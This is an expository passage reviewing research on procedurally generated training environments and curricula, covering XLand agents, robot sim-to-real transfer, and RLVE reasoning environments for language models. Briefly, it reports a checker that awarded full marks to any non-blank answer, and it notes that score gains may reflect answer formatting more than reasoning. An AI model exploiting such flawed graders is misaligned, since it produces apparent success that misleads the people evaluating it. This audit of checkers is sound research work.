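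Later versions of the agent also hid and sought better than earlier ones in hide and seek. Training did not include that exact game, but it did include games where the agent had to see another player who was pursuing some other goal. This improvement suggests that the agent can combine skills from different games, which a large space of goals should encourage.

But much of XLand never changes. The controls, the physics, the gadgets and the kinds of object are the same in every task, and every goal uses the same few relations in the same coded format. The agent could not receive a goal such as "build a tower that won't fall over" unless someone first expressed it in those relations. (SIMA 2, a later DeepMind agent, takes instructions in ordinary language.)

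How the researchers selected agents also limits the claim. They chose agents by their scores on validation tasks, which came from the same generators as the training and test tasks. No test task influenced the choice, so the agent had not simply memorised the test. But this procedure favours agents that do well on whatever those generators produce, even if they rely on habits that would fail elsewhere.

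The agent had a habit of walking into holes, which was always safe in training because XLand's training worlds contain no pits that a player cannot climb out of. When the researchers put such a pit in a hand-made world, with the target on the far side, the agent fell in and was stuck. No generated task could have revealed this problem.

The 11,746 tasks are therefore a same-generator test, though an unusually varied one, and the hand-made tasks are a new-kind test. There was no outside test, so the results are evidence of general ability in XLand's games but provide little evidence about games from another simulator.

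### AdA: working out hidden rules

Some tasks can't be solved reliably on the first attempt, however skilled the player. If one pair of objects combines into the target and another pair destroys it, and the player can't know which is which, the first try is partly a guess. Bauer, Baumli and colleagues (2023), in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, trained an agent called AdA (Adaptive Agent) for tasks like this.

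Their version of XLand adds *production rules*. For example, when a yellow sphere comes near a black cube, both might disappear and a purple cube appear. The generator picks a goal with a single relation, then adds a chain of one to four rules that the agent must trigger to create the objects it needs. It also adds up to ten irrelevant objects, and dead-end rules that may use up something essential. It can hide some or all of the rules' details from the agent. The researchers estimate that this space contains at least 10⁴⁰ tasks.

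AdA gets several trials at the same task, each lasting 10 to 40 seconds. The world resets between trials but the agent's memory does not, so it can apply what it learned in earlier trials. The network's weights stay fixed during testing, so all the learning takes place in the agent's memory, a Transformer that can look back over roughly the last 1,800 steps. Unlike the 2021 agent, AdA also observes its reward. In training it gets one to six trials per task and earns reward in all of them, which makes it worthwhile to experiment early and use the results later. Researchers call this approach *meta-reinforcement learning* because training teaches the agent how to learn.

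In one hand-made task, the goal is to hold a black cube, but the world starts without one. One hidden rule creates the cube, and another destroys the objects needed to make it. In the early trials, AdA tries different pairs of objects and sometimes triggers the destructive rule. Once it has found the right pair, it goes straight for those objects and takes shorter routes. When given eight trials, it scores almost as well on the last one as a copy trained further on the task.

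Bauer and colleagues tested AdA on 1,000 held-out generated tasks. They scored only the last trial, as a share of the best result from a version of AdA trained further on the test tasks. With more trials, AdA improved on over 80% of the tasks, with the biggest gain from one trial to two. When given only one trial, it matched an agent trained only on single trials, so training over several trials did not make it worse at single attempts.

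Agents trained with at most six trials stopped improving after about 13. When the researchers raised the limit to 24 and lengthened the memory to match, the agent kept improving for more than half an hour of play on one task.

### Comparing ways to choose AdA's tasks

The AdA paper compared three ways of choosing training tasks. The first drew them uniformly at random from a pool. The second adapted the 2021 filter, playing each candidate task ten times and comparing the agent with a policy that does nothing. The third was a version of robust PLR, which replays tasks where the agent's reward predictions are least accurate.

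The researchers had to adjust PLR for repeated trials. In early trials the agent is still experimenting, so large errors are normal and don't mean it has more to learn from training. They therefore used errors only from the last trial, when the agent should have worked out the rules. They also corrected for the number and length of trials, so that PLR would not favour tasks merely for having few or long trials.

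Both selection methods did much better than random choice, both in single attempts and after many trials. PLR did better than the filter, especially with many trials. The training tasks grew more complex under both methods, although neither selected for complexity directly. Each result comes from a single training run, which the researchers justify by saying that repeated runs differed little.

They also compared the methods by total computation, which was missing for several of the maze methods. Choosing tasks still helped. The filter was slightly ahead of PLR early on, perhaps because its ten trials per candidate found better tasks, but PLR later overtook it.

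This supports a curriculum more strongly than the maze experiments did, probably because random tasks with chains of hidden rules, like the large random levels in Kinetix, are seldom the right difficulty for the agent. It doesn't show that PLR ranks tasks accurately, since leaving out tasks that are far too hard or already mastered could explain much of its advantage over random choice.

### More tasks and larger networks

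Bauer and colleagues found that agents with networks of the same size scored higher after training on a pool of 25 billion tasks than on one of 200 million. The difference was greater for the larger network, and the researchers conclude that large networks are especially prone to overfitting to the smaller pool.

The 200 million tasks combined only 4,000 worlds with 50,000 games, so each world appeared in many tasks, and an agent could become familiar with particular worlds or games without ever repeating a whole task. This may explain why a larger pool still helped, even though 10,000 levels were enough to close most of the gap in Procgen. The larger pool combined 50,000 worlds with 500,000 games. Because the experiment changed both numbers together, it can't show whether new worlds or new games helped more.

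Scores also rose fairly steadily as the researchers increased the size of the Transformer from 6 million to 265 million parameters. The gains were greatest with many trials and on the tasks where agents did worst. When the researchers accounted for how much computation each network used, however, the largest was not always the best choice.

The larger networks also needed a good start to learn well, even with a rich supply of tasks. In a version with two-player tasks, a 265-million-parameter Transformer trained from scratch did much worse than one with 23 million. When the larger network first spent four billion steps imitating a trained agent of the smaller size, it overtook the smaller network.

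Training the main single-player agent and its teacher took about five weeks on 64 of Google's specialised processors, and AdA was still improving at the end. XLand-MiniGrid, an open-source project from 2023, lets researchers study similar tasks with less computing power. It recreates the changing goals and rules in a two-dimensional grid world that runs quickly on graphics processors. Because it leaves out the 3D physics and first-person vision, experiments in it can test ideas about rules and curricula but do not replicate AdA's results.

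### AdA and human players

To find out whether AdA adapts as quickly as people, Bauer and colleagues recruited 100 human players for 30 hand-made tasks. The players first completed 23 practice tasks to learn the controls and how the rules work. Because players would remember a task they had already tried, each player attempted each task only once, with a set number of trials from one to eight. The researchers collected about 19 results for each combination of task and number of trials.

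Both AdA and the human players improved with more trials, and on most tasks AdA's scores rose at least as steeply as theirs. The absolute scores are harder to compare because some players reported lag, which may have lowered their results, and the players saw the world in much sharper detail than AdA did, which may have helped them. To account for the lag, the researchers also compared each group with its own best score.

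AdA failed a task that people solved, which required using one object as a tool to move another. Such situations are extremely rare in the generated tasks, so this failure resembles the 2021 agent's trouble with the pit. AdA did better on some tasks that people could not solve, probably because the controls were too demanding for them.

"Human timescale" refers only to the number of trials on a new task. Before the comparison, AdA had trained for 100 billion steps, or more than a century of continuous play, while the players had 23 practice tasks and whatever they knew from ordinary life. The researchers kept the hand-made tasks out of training, but they used scores on hand-made tasks to choose the training settings for their best agent. This probably gave AdA only a small advantage, since choosing a few settings reveals far less about a task than training on it.

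## Robots trained in generated simulations and tested in the physical world

AdA and its predecessor were trained and tested only in XLand. Working in a laboratory or a forest is a strict test of whether a robot trained in simulation can generalise, because no simulator setting reproduces the physical world exactly. Real motors respond late, gears have slack and rubber fingertips deform, and engineers can model such effects only roughly.

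*Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2019) measured how random variation in simulated training images affected a network's accuracy on real ones. The network estimated a cube's orientation from camera images. When its training images had no random variation in lighting, materials or camera position, its average error was 4 degrees in simulation and 129 degrees on real images. With the variation, its average error was 6.5 degrees in simulation and 7.8 degrees on real images.

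### Ranges that widen as the policy improves

Akkaya and colleagues at OpenAI trained a policy in simulation for a five-fingered robot hand to turn the faces of a Rubik's Cube. They could not model the cube's springs and friction precisely, so they varied the properties of the simulated cubes and hands widely. In ordinary domain randomisation, engineers set the range of each property manually. The team's method, *automatic domain randomisation* (ADR), adjusts the ranges according to the policy's results.

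For each property i, such as friction or cube size, the generator draws a value λᵢ uniformly between a lower bound φᵢᴸ and an upper bound φᵢᴴ. Both bounds start at the same value, calibrated to the physical robot, so training begins in a single environment.

Suppose the range for gravity has grown to 8–12 m/s². The program picks one property and one limit of its range at random, say the upper limit for gravity. It sets gravity to 12, draws a value for every other property from that property's range, and counts how many goals the policy achieves. After enough runs, it averages the counts. If the average is above a high threshold, the upper limit rises by a fixed step, perhaps to 12.1. If the average is below a low threshold, the limit falls to 11.9, and otherwise it stays the same. By the end of training, gravity ranged from 6 to 14 m/s² and the width of the Rubik's Cube from 4.9 to 6.6 cm.

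Unlike the adaptive rule in the 2018 arcade experiments, ADR keeps the earlier conditions and adds harder ones around them. To measure how far the ranges have spread, the researchers average the logarithms of their widths:

H = (1/d) Σᵢ log(φᵢᴴ − φᵢᴸ),

where d is the number of properties. An increase of 0.1 in H means that the ranges are typically about 10% wider.

### Wider ranges and physical success

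The team first tested ADR on a simpler task, in which the hand turns a block to one target orientation after another. A trial ends when the hand drops the block, runs out of time or reaches 50 targets. The team ran 500 simulated trials and 10 physical ones for each policy.

| Training ranges | Width, H | Average targets, simulated | Average targets, physical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, chosen by hand, 13.8 days | – | 42.5 | 2.7 |
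| ADR, after 0.6 days | −0.881 | 21.0 | 1.4 |
| ADR, after 4.4 days | −0.135 | 34.4 | 3.2 |
| ADR, after 13.8 days | 0.126 | 40.5 | 13.3 |
| ADR, longer and larger run | 0.305 | 45.0 | 16.0 |
| ADR, longest run | 0.393 | 46.7 | 32.0 |

The fairest comparison is between the two policies trained for 13.8 days, which had the same network and settings apart from the ranges. The policy with fixed ranges scored slightly higher in simulation, where the test used almost the same hand-chosen ranges as its training, but the ADR policy reached five times as many targets on the physical hand.

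The hand-chosen ranges had once worked better. An older policy trained with them averaged 18.8 targets in its original physical tests, but only 4.0 when Akkaya and colleagues reran it after changing the hand and its surroundings. Engineers had tuned those ranges to the earlier equipment, whereas ADR needed no such retuning.

Physical success rose with the width of the ranges, but the first three ADR rows come from different points in a single run, so the later policies had also trained for longer. To separate the two effects, the researchers trained new policies with the ranges fixed from the start at widths that ADR had reached. ADR achieved high scores much sooner than any of them, and policies with wider fixed ranges learned more slowly. This test, which was run only in simulation, suggests that gradual widening matters mainly because it makes very broad training practical, and that the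 breadth itself probably accounts for most of the physical gain.

### How much of the Rubik's Cube the hand solved

OpenAI's *Solving Rubik's Cube with a robot hand* (2019) announced that the company had trained two neural networks "to solve the Rubik's Cube". *Cube Controversy*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that the result drew both acclaim and criticism. One dispute is over what the networks had learned. An existing program, Kociemba's solver, worked out the sequence of moves, and the networks learned to track the cube and carry out the moves. Akkaya and colleagues say this plainly in their paper, which treats the problem as one of sensing and control. The experiment is therefore evidence of dexterity and doesn't test whether a network can learn to solve the puzzle.

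The success rate is the other disputed point. The researchers gave the hand a solved cube and had it apply one fixed scramble, which they consider as difficult as solving a scrambled cube. The sequence required 26 quarter turns and 17 flips of the whole cube, 43 steps in all. In ten attempts, the best policy completed at least half the steps six times and the whole sequence twice. If every step were equally risky, a 20% completion rate would mean the hand succeeded at about 96% of steps, so even a fairly reliable hand usually drops the cube or gets stuck before the end.

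The 20% figure is for scrambles that need 26 quarter turns, the most any scramble can need, and almost all scrambles need fewer. The 60% figure is for scrambles that need 15. Both results relied on a cube with built-in sensors that reported its face angles. With cameras alone, the same policy got halfway in two of ten attempts and never finished.

After the same two weeks of training, a policy with hand-chosen ranges averaged 1.8 steps and an ADR policy averaged 3.8. The best ADR policy averaged 26.8, but it trained for months while the team kept improving the simulator and the network, and the project used about 13,000 years of simulated experience. The two strongest policies averaged 17.8 and 26.8 steps with almost equally wide ranges (0.467 and 0.479), so longer training or luck over ten trials explains that difference better than range width does.

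The hand could still turn and flip the cube when the researchers put a rubber glove on it, tied some of its fingers together or prodded the cube with a toy giraffe. They did not measure success rates under these conditions. In 10,000 simulated trials, they measured how the policy adjusts. The first flip took about 1.6 seconds longer than later ones, which settled at about 4 seconds. When the researchers erased its memory mid-trial, the policy slowed down and then recovered. Like AdA, the policy adapts through its memory, but it adapts to the properties of the hand and cube rather than to new rules.

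### ANYmal: choosing terrain that is neither too easy nor too hard

*Learning Quadrupedal Locomotion over Challenging Terrain* (Lee, Hwangbo and colleagues, 2020) describes a controller for ANYmal, a four-legged robot that senses the ground without cameras, using only its joints and a motion sensor. Learning to walk directly from these sensors proved too hard, so the researchers first trained a "teacher" policy that received exact information about the simulated ground and its contact with the feet. A "student" policy then learned to imitate the teacher using only the last two seconds of readings from the robot's own sensors.

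The generator builds hills, steps and stairs from settings such as step height. For each terrain, the program measures *traversability*, the share of time steps in which the robot moves in the commanded direction at more than 0.2 metres per second, about a third of its top speed. The aim is to train on terrain with traversability between 50% and 90%. This resembles POET's rule of keeping courses with intermediate scores, but here all the terrain trains one general controller.

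To find such terrain, the researchers use a *particle filter*, which maintains a collection of settings and updates it as the robot improves:

1. The robot attempts several terrains built from each setting.
2. Each setting gets a weight equal to the share of attempts that fell within the 50–90% band.
3. The program draws a new collection at random in proportion to these weights. A setting that landed in the band in eight of ten attempts gets about four times as many copies as one that did so in two of ten.
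4. Some copies shift to a neighbouring value, for instance a slightly higher step, so the collection can move towards harder terrain.

The attempts also serve as training, so the selection requires no extra simulation. The program keeps using some earlier settings so that the robot doesn't forget how to handle them.

For comparison, Lee and colleagues trained a teacher on terrain drawn uniformly from the whole generator. This teacher succeeded much less often on test slopes and steps, and its reward levelled off sooner. Many of the random terrains were too hard, so the robot fell early and learned little. The comparison was run in simulation because the teacher needs information that a physical robot doesn't have. It supports the curriculum as a way to learn walking, but it doesn't measure how much the curriculum contributed outdoors.

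More recent work suggests that the exact selection rule matters less than having a reasonable one. *Predictive Safety Curricula for Robust Legged Locomotion* (2026) compared adaptive terrain rules on a newer ANYmal in simulation. On one difficult mix of terrain, the best rule had a failure rate of 4.8% and the next best 6.2%. On a harder mix, the rates were 6.7% and 7.2%.

### On ground the simulator could not produce

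All of ANYmal's training terrain was rigid. Lee and colleagues took the robot through mud, snow, moss, running water, loose rubble and thick vegetation, none of which the simulator could represent. In their forest experiments, the learned controller never failed, while the robot often fell or got stuck when using an established hand-designed controller. On moss, where the robot could walk with either, it averaged 0.45 metres per second with the learned controller and 0.20 with the hand-designed one.

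The controller also drove two robots through four one-hour missions in the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, a competition to explore underground spaces, without failure. In another test, a robot climbed steps of up to 13.4 cm with a 10 kg load, almost a quarter of its own weight, although no training run had included a load.

The robot's reaction to a trapped foot may help explain how training on rigid terrain could prepare it for vegetation and mud. When a foot hits an obstacle, the controller lifts it higher on the next stride. One front foot normally rose 12.9 cm, but rose 22.5 cm after getting caught. The researchers did not program this reflex. It presumably works on a branch as well as on a simulated step because both produce similar resistance at the joints.

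The field results are stronger evidence of generalisation than a high score on new simulated hills. But they cannot be credited to the terrain generator alone, because the teacher, the memory and an accurate model of the motors also contributed. A student trained without a teacher could not even climb a slope in simulation.

### A thousand generated bodies

A generator can also vary the robot. In *Towards Embodiment Scaling Laws in Robot Locomotion* (2025), a program generated 1,012 simulated robots with two, four or six legs, varying their proportions, the number of knees and the range of their joints. The researchers trained a separate expert policy for each of 817 robots, then trained a single policy to imitate them all. This single policy receives a description of the body it controls.

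Policies trained on more bodies scored higher on simulated bodies they had not controlled in training. The gains levelled off at about 100 bodies for four- and six-legged robots but continued for humanoids. Collecting more demonstrations from only 5% of the bodies soon stopped helping, so the benefit came from the variety of bodies and not just the amount of data.

The best policy also controlled two commercial robots that were not in the training set. The four-legged Unitree Go2 walked on grass, gravel and cobblestones, and developed a stable limp when the researchers restricted one knee. The humanoid Unitree H1 walked on flat laboratory flooring, but less well. The physical tests did not include policies trained on fewer bodies, so the scaling result was shown only in simulation.

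### More houses or more demonstrations?

Researchers have measured how the physical success of robot arms depends on the number of generated variants. *MolmoB0T* (2026), from the research institute Ai2, used more than 200,000 generated indoor scenes. Scripted planners moved objects in these scenes under varied lighting, textures, friction and camera angles, producing 1.7 million demonstrations. A policy called MolmoBot learned by imitating them. It started from a model already trained on ordinary images and text, but it had no data from physical robots. The training used broad randomisation and no adaptive difficulty.

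In four real rooms, MolmoBot put everyday objects in the requested place in 95 of 120 attempts (79%). π0.5, a leading model trained on more than 10,000 hours of real-world robot data, succeeded in 47 (39%). Some of this difference is due to camera positions that were unfamiliar to π0.5. In the kitchen, where the camera position was familiar from its training, π0.5 succeeded in 19 of 30 attempts and MolmoBot in 21. A comparison of two models with the same network design tests the data more directly. The one trained on the simulated demonstrations succeeded 47% of the time, compared with 9% for the original, an older model trained on real demonstrations.

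The researchers then varied one part of the training data at a time and tested the resulting policies on picking up objects:

- Going from 10,000 to 50,000 demonstrations, with the same scenes and kinds of object, improved physical success.
- Going from 10 to 100 kinds of object improved simulated success, but physical success soon levelled off.
- Adding more houses, with the number of demonstrations fixed at 50,000, made little difference in either setting.

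The Ai2 team suggests that the shapes of objects and the ways of grasping them matter more for this task than the look of the room, which the pretrained image model may already handle. But each physical result comes from 30 attempts, so the experiment could easily miss a moderate benefit from extra houses. For example, 15 successes in 30 would be consistent with a true success rate from 31% to 69%.

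Choi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Sim-to-Real VLA Reinforcement Learning with Generative 3D Worlds*, did find a benefit from more scenes. They built tabletop scenes with a language model and a 3D generator, then trained robot policies in them with reinforcement learning. In simulation, policies trained on 50 scenes succeeded on unseen scenes 24.7 percentage points more often than policies trained on one. The difference from the MolmoBot result may arise because each new scene added objects as well as a background, and because the comparison started from a single scene, where extra variety should help most. In 240 physical trials, training on 100 scenes raised the success rate from 21.7% to 75%, but the policy had first learned from real robot demonstrations. The team did not report how physical success changed with the number of scenes.

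Broad simulated practice seems to help most when the physical scene differs from the one a robot has prepared for. In *SkillWeaver* (2026), one set of policies trained only on simulated copies of the target scene, while another also practised in many other simulated scenes. The extra practice raised physical success from 31% to 63% in the original arrangement, and from 1% to 57% when the objects swapped positions. *Zero-HLM* (2026) reports a similar pattern for a humanoid that walks to a table and handles objects. In the standard arrangement, training on 100 generated demonstrations worked about as well as training on 100 real ones. In changed arrangements, 800 generated demonstrations gave 69% success, compared with 23% for the 100 real ones. The larger number of demonstrations may account for part of that difference, though the main attraction of simulation is that it can cheaply generate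 hundreds more.

### Robust at one skill, untested at others

Policies trained in simulation don't always transfer to physical robots. In *WCM* (2026), a policy trained on 16,800 simulated samples could not pick up any physical objects. *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation* (2026) reports an average physical success rate of 5.6% for policies that had only imitated simulated demonstrations. Reinforcement learning in an unvaried simulator raised the rate to 33.4%, and adding domain randomisation raised it to 42.8%, although the policies trained with domain randomisation scored 70.8% in unfamiliar simulated conditions.

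Success also varies by skill. *AffordSim* (2026) took policies trained only in its generated simulations and tested them on four physical tasks, with ten attempts each. The best policy put a banana on a plate four times, poured from a scoop into a bowl three times and hung a mug on a rack once. MolmoBot's door-opening version succeeded 78% of the time in simulation but opened real doors in only two of nine attempts. Hardware faults interrupted several attempts, and two of the three doors had handles on the right, which were rare in training.

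The successful physical tests therefore show that a robot can perform a practised skill under unfamiliar conditions, not that it can learn a new one. ANYmal crosses mud, which was absent from its training, but it can only trot, and Lee and colleagues note that it would walk off a cliff if commanded to. The OpenAI team trained separate policies for the block and the Rubik's Cube. MolmoBot is more flexible because it follows written instructions and handles unfamiliar objects, but its tasks are still variations on picking up, placing and opening. Its simulator covers only rigid and hinged objects, so training in more houses would not teach it to fold a towel.

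## RLVE: language models trained on generated reasoning problems

Language models can practise on generated puzzles without any loss of realism, because a generated Sudoku is as real as any other. A robot's simulator, by contrast, only approximates the physical world. It is less clear whether practising on puzzles makes language models better at anything else. The most thorough test so far is RLVE, which trained small models on 400 types of problem and measured their performance on types they had never seen.

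### How a program sets and marks problems

In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, or RLVR, the language model is the policy, each written problem is a level, and a program grades the answer. The model usually attempts each problem several times and, as with the mazes, learns nothing from it if every attempt earns the same reward.

The program that checks answers does not have to be able to solve the problem. In one RLVE environment, the generator creates a function and differentiates it, and the model must recover the function from its derivative. The checker differentiates the model's answer and compares the result with the derivative in the question, which is much easier than integrating. In another environment, the model must find a route that visits every point of a network exactly once. The generator builds the network by creating such a route and adding random connections,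 and the checker only has to follow the model's route.

### Reasoning Gym

Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues (2025) released *REASONING GYM*, a set of more than 100 problem generators with matching checkers, covering algebra, geometry, logic, graphs, games and other subjects. Each generator has difficulty settings, such as the length of a word or the number of points in a graph.

To test transfer within a subject, they trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a model with 3 billion parameters, on several problem types from one subject and tested it on a withheld type. Accuracy rose from 5.0% to 16.7% in algebra, from 52.3% to 59.7% on algorithmic problems and from 89.7% to 96.0% in arithmetic. The gains in cognition (40.3% to 42.3%) and games (0% to 3.3%) could be due to chance, since each test had only 50 problems.

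Some of the gains across subjects were larger. Training on algorithmic problems raised accuracy in algebra from 23.8% to 52.9% and geometry from 0.8% to 23.2%. Training on games raised algebra to 45.6%, even though the model learned little about the games. After training on algebra or on games, accuracy on ARC, a set of visual pattern puzzles written out as text, fell slightly, from 6.5% to about 4.2%.

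Training on games nearly doubled an algebra score, which is surprising. The model may have learned to present its answers in the form the checkers expect, which would raise scores in every subject. Stojanovski and colleagues attribute part of the early rise in training reward to formatting, and the transfer scores do not separate better formatting from better reasoning.

After practice on generated mathematics, the Qwen model's score on MATH, an established benchmark of competition problems, rose from 48.5% to 58.2%, while that of a Llama model of the same size rose from 45.1% to 46.2%. On GSM8K, an established benchmark of school word problems, both models gained half a point, which is less than the margin of error.

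One experiment used adaptive difficulty to train a model to spell words backwards. The model began with three-letter words and moved on to longer ones whenever its performance exceeded 70% over 20 training steps. It learned faster and finished with higher accuracy than a model that practised on all lengths from the start.

Generated problems can contain mistakes. Sileo, Lacombe and Kachler (2026), in *Reasoning Core*, checked 105 Reasoning Gym tasks and confirmed serious defects in 13. One checker gave full marks to any non-blank answer. They had repaired their own rival collection in the same way during development, so they do not treat the audit as a ranking.

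### RLVE's difficulty rule

In *RLVE* (Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Verifiable Environments), Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2026) built 400 environments by hand, each with its own adaptive difficulty. Each environment is a whole type of problem, comparable to one game in Procgen. Many come from programming competitions, but the model must work out the answer by reasoning, without running code.

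Difficulty is a whole number starting at 0, with no upper limit. The researchers designed the levels so that a model that can solve the harder problems in an environment must also be able to solve the easier ones. In the sorting environment, for example, the list contains roughly 3 × 1.1ᵈ numbers at difficulty d. That gives 3 at difficulty 0, about 20 at difficulty 20 and more than 41,000 at difficulty 100.

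Training in each environment starts at difficulty 0. The program keeps a range of difficulties and draws each new problem from it at random, with equal chances. It counts correct answers only at the top of the range. Once it has at least 128 answers there (16 attempts at each of eight problems), it checks the accuracy. If this is 90% or more, the top of the range rises by one. Otherwise the range stays the same, and in both cases the count starts again. The range can hold four difficulties, so when a fifth would enter, the easiest drops out. Here is an invented run:

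| Check | Range | Correct at the top difficulty | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 120 of 128 (94%) | Add difficulty 1 |
| 2 | 0–1 | 117 of 128 (91%) | Add difficulty 2 |
| 3 | 0–2 | 118 of 128 (92%) | Add difficulty 3 |
| 4 | 0–3 | 104 of 128 (81%) | No change |
| 5 | 0–3 | 116 of 128 (91%) | Add difficulty 4, drop difficulty 0 |

After the fifth check, the model practises on difficulties 1 to 4. Unlike the 2018 rule for arcade games, this rule never makes the problems easier, even if the model gets worse.

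The 90% threshold is above the 50% success rate at which learnability peaks, and once the range is full, the model has already passed three of its four difficulties. At a 90% success rate, about four problems in five still produce a mixture of right and wrong answers, because the model attempts each problem 16 times. If every attempt has an independent 90% chance of success, all 16 succeed only 0.9¹⁶ ≈ 19% of the time. The training algorithm discards those problems and draws replacements.

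### Adaptive difficulty against fixed ranges

Zeng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Base, a 7-billion-parameter model, on sorting alone and on multiplication alone. In each case they compared the adaptive rule with three fixed difficulty ranges: 0–1, 0–20 and 0–100.

With the difficulty range 0–1, the model mastered all the problems, and the share of useful ones eventually fell to zero. With the two wider ranges, some problems stayed useful, but far fewer than under the adaptive rule. At least in sorting, much of the widest range was impossible because the model could write at most 8,192 tokens (words or parts of words) in one response, and a list of 41,000 numbers would not fit.

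The test problems from the same environment had difficulties from 0 to 19, which gave the range 0–20 an advantage because it matched them almost exactly. The adaptive rule still did as well or better, and it also did better on types of problem that the model had not practised.

Finding a good fixed difficulty range by trial and error is feasible for one environment but impractical for hundreds, because difficulty 5 may be trivial in one and impossible in another. When Zeng and colleagues trained four models on 256 environments together, the top difficulties after 400 training steps ranged from 0 to 12. A fixed range of 0–20 in every environment gave consistently worse results.

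That fixed range included many problems harder than any the adaptive runs reached. The researchers did not try fixing each environment's range at the difficulties the adaptive run reached there, so the experiment shows the value of a suitable range for each environment, but not of raising the difficulty gradually. *Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity* (2026) gives a reason for caution about gradual increases, since an even mixture of difficulties did better in its synthetic logic problems than a staged curriculum with the same training budget.

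### More problems or more kinds of problem

The most informative RLVE experiment varied the number of training environments and kept the rest of the set-up the same. The smallest collection contained only multiplication. The next added division, sorting and a number game, and larger collections had 16 and 256 environments. Each collection included all the smaller ones. The researchers trained four models on each collection and tested them on 2,500 problems from 50 environments withheld from training.

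For all four models, accuracy on the withheld environments rose with each larger collection.

Adding examples to an ordinary dataset usually adds both new problems and new kinds of problem, so it is hard to tell which of them helped. In RLVE, even the multiplication run had an endless supply of new problems that became harder as the model improved, so the larger collections added only more kinds of problem. With 256 environments, a model spent on average less than half a per cent of its training on each one, yet it did better on unfamiliar types than a model that had specialised. Varying the number of levels in Procgen could not show this, because the levels all came from a single game.

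The smallest collections were mostly arithmetic, so the larger ones differed in subject as well as size, and a different choice of four environments might have done better. The test used kinds of problem withheld from training, but most of the problems share a style, and some withheld environments had close relatives in training. For example, the researchers withheld the puzzle CountdownClose but included CountdownEqual in the 256 training environments. The test also used only difficulties 0 to 4.

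Two other teams have repeated the experiment with environments that language models helped to write. *SCALER* (Xu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) converted programming problems into 2,739 environments and found that scores on outside benchmarks rose with each increase in the number of environments, from 8 to 64, 512 and the full set.

*ReSyn* (He, Weir and colleagues, 2026) kept the total at about 16,000 problems and divided it in three different ways. It then tested each model on BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), a set of 23 reasoning tasks on which the untrained model scored 65.9%.

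| Environments | Problems in each | Score on BBH |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 640 | 71.2% |
| 100 | 160 | 69.9% |
| 400 | 40 | 75.2% |

The largest collection did best, but 100 environments did slightly worse than 25. Each row comes from one random selection of environments, so the choice of environments may matter as much as a fourfold difference in their number. He and colleagues took many of their topic keywords from BBH tasks, so BBH is not fully independent of the training set.

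### Results on outside benchmarks

Zeng and colleagues then trained on all 400 environments and tested the models on six benchmarks written by others. Four test competition-style mathematics, one tests programming and one tests logical reasoning. None closely resembles RLVE's puzzles.

The researchers started with ProRL-1.5B-v2, a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had already been trained with reinforcement learning for more than 20,000 GPU-hours on about 136,000 problems and had stopped improving. (A GPU-hour is one hour's use of one graphics processor.) About 1,100 GPU-hours of RLVE raised its average score by 3.37 percentage points, compared with 0.49 points from another 3,600 GPU-hours of the original training.

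This comparison somewhat overstates RLVE's advantage. The model had already learned what it could from its old problems, so almost any good new ones might have helped. Another team did the continued training, and the two runs probably differed in other settings as well.

In a second, cleaner comparison, Zeng and colleagues started from OpenThinker3-1.5B, which had not yet had reinforcement learning for reasoning. They trained one copy with RLVE and another, in the same way, on DeepMath-103K, a collection of about 103,000 difficult mathematics problems. The RLVE copy scored about 2 points higher on average. It was ahead in programming, logic and two of the mathematics benchmarks, and about level on the other two, which come from the AIME school competition. DeepMath-103K took about $138,000 and 127,000 GPU-hours to build. The researchers consider RLVE far cheaper, though they did not estimate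 the cost of their own work writing 400 environments.

Xu and colleagues independently compared training on RLVE with training on mathematics datasets, and the result depended on the model. A 1.7-billion-parameter model averaged 37.8% across five benchmarks after RLVE training, slightly less than after training on DeepMath-103K (39.1%) or on 7,500 older competition problems (38.9%). A 4-billion-parameter model did better with RLVE, averaging 53.5%, compared with 51.1% for DeepMath-103K and 52.0% for the competition problems. Xu and colleagues' own method scored highest with both models.

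The evidence for RLVE comes from models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. Training on its puzzles raised benchmark scores by at most a few points more than training on other data. Nobody has shown that a leading model would gain as much from the same puzzles.

### When the practice does not carry over

Pang and Wang (2026) describe a sharper failure in *Not All Reasoning Generalizes*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to work out which strings of digits a function could have turned into a given output. For example, if the function replaces each digit with its remainder after division by 3 and the output is 102, the model must find two inputs that produce it, such as 102 and 435. Working back from the function's rule is a better method than guessing whole inputs and checking them one at a time.

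The trained model was right about 90% of the time on new functions of the type and size it had practised, and it reasoned backwards in 85% of its answers. It still scored above 80% when it had to find more solutions, but its score fell to 6% on functions that change the length of the string. The model had learned a sound method in training and had not been cheating, but in the harder tests it often abandoned that method and guessed until it ran out of space.

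Pang and Wang then added a second kind of problem, mixing in an equal share of functions for which each output has exactly one possible input. These were not clearly harder, and they looked less like the test, which asked for several solutions. Yet the model trained on the mixture used the good method almost twice as often on the harder tests and scored much higher. This agrees with RLVE's result on the number of environments, and suggests that a new kind of problem can reward a general method more reliably than extra practice on the old kind.

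Narrow training can also do harm. In *PuzzleCraft* (2025), models that work with images improved at whichever visual puzzle they practised but got worse at the others, while training on a mixture of puzzles gave strong gains on all of them. *Scaling the Scaling Logic* (2026) reports that adding ARC puzzles to a mixture of mathematics and generated logic problems coincided with a drop of 3.9 to 5.0 points on AIME. The generated logic problems themselves had been useful. Training on new puzzles, which a program evolved from an existing collection, gave a score on AIME 2025 that was 4.9 points higher than training on the same number of old ones.

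The gains from training often carry over only to similar tasks. *ArgGYM* (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model on arguments whose rules have exceptions and priorities. The model's success rate rose by about 30 points on task combinations it had not seen in training, and by about as much on problems harder than those in training. Among thirteen outside benchmarks, however, it improved mainly on those that also state their rules and exceptions explicitly.

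The content of the problems matters too. *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026) trained models on synthetic logic problems of increasing richness. For about the same number of training steps, the average gain on outside benchmarks rose from 2.3 points with the simplest logic to 6.3 with the richest. The training method also matters. In *Learning from Synthetic Data Improves Multi-hop Reasoning* (2026), reinforcement learning on problems about invented facts improved performance on real questions that require combining several facts, but imitating worked solutions to the same problems did not.

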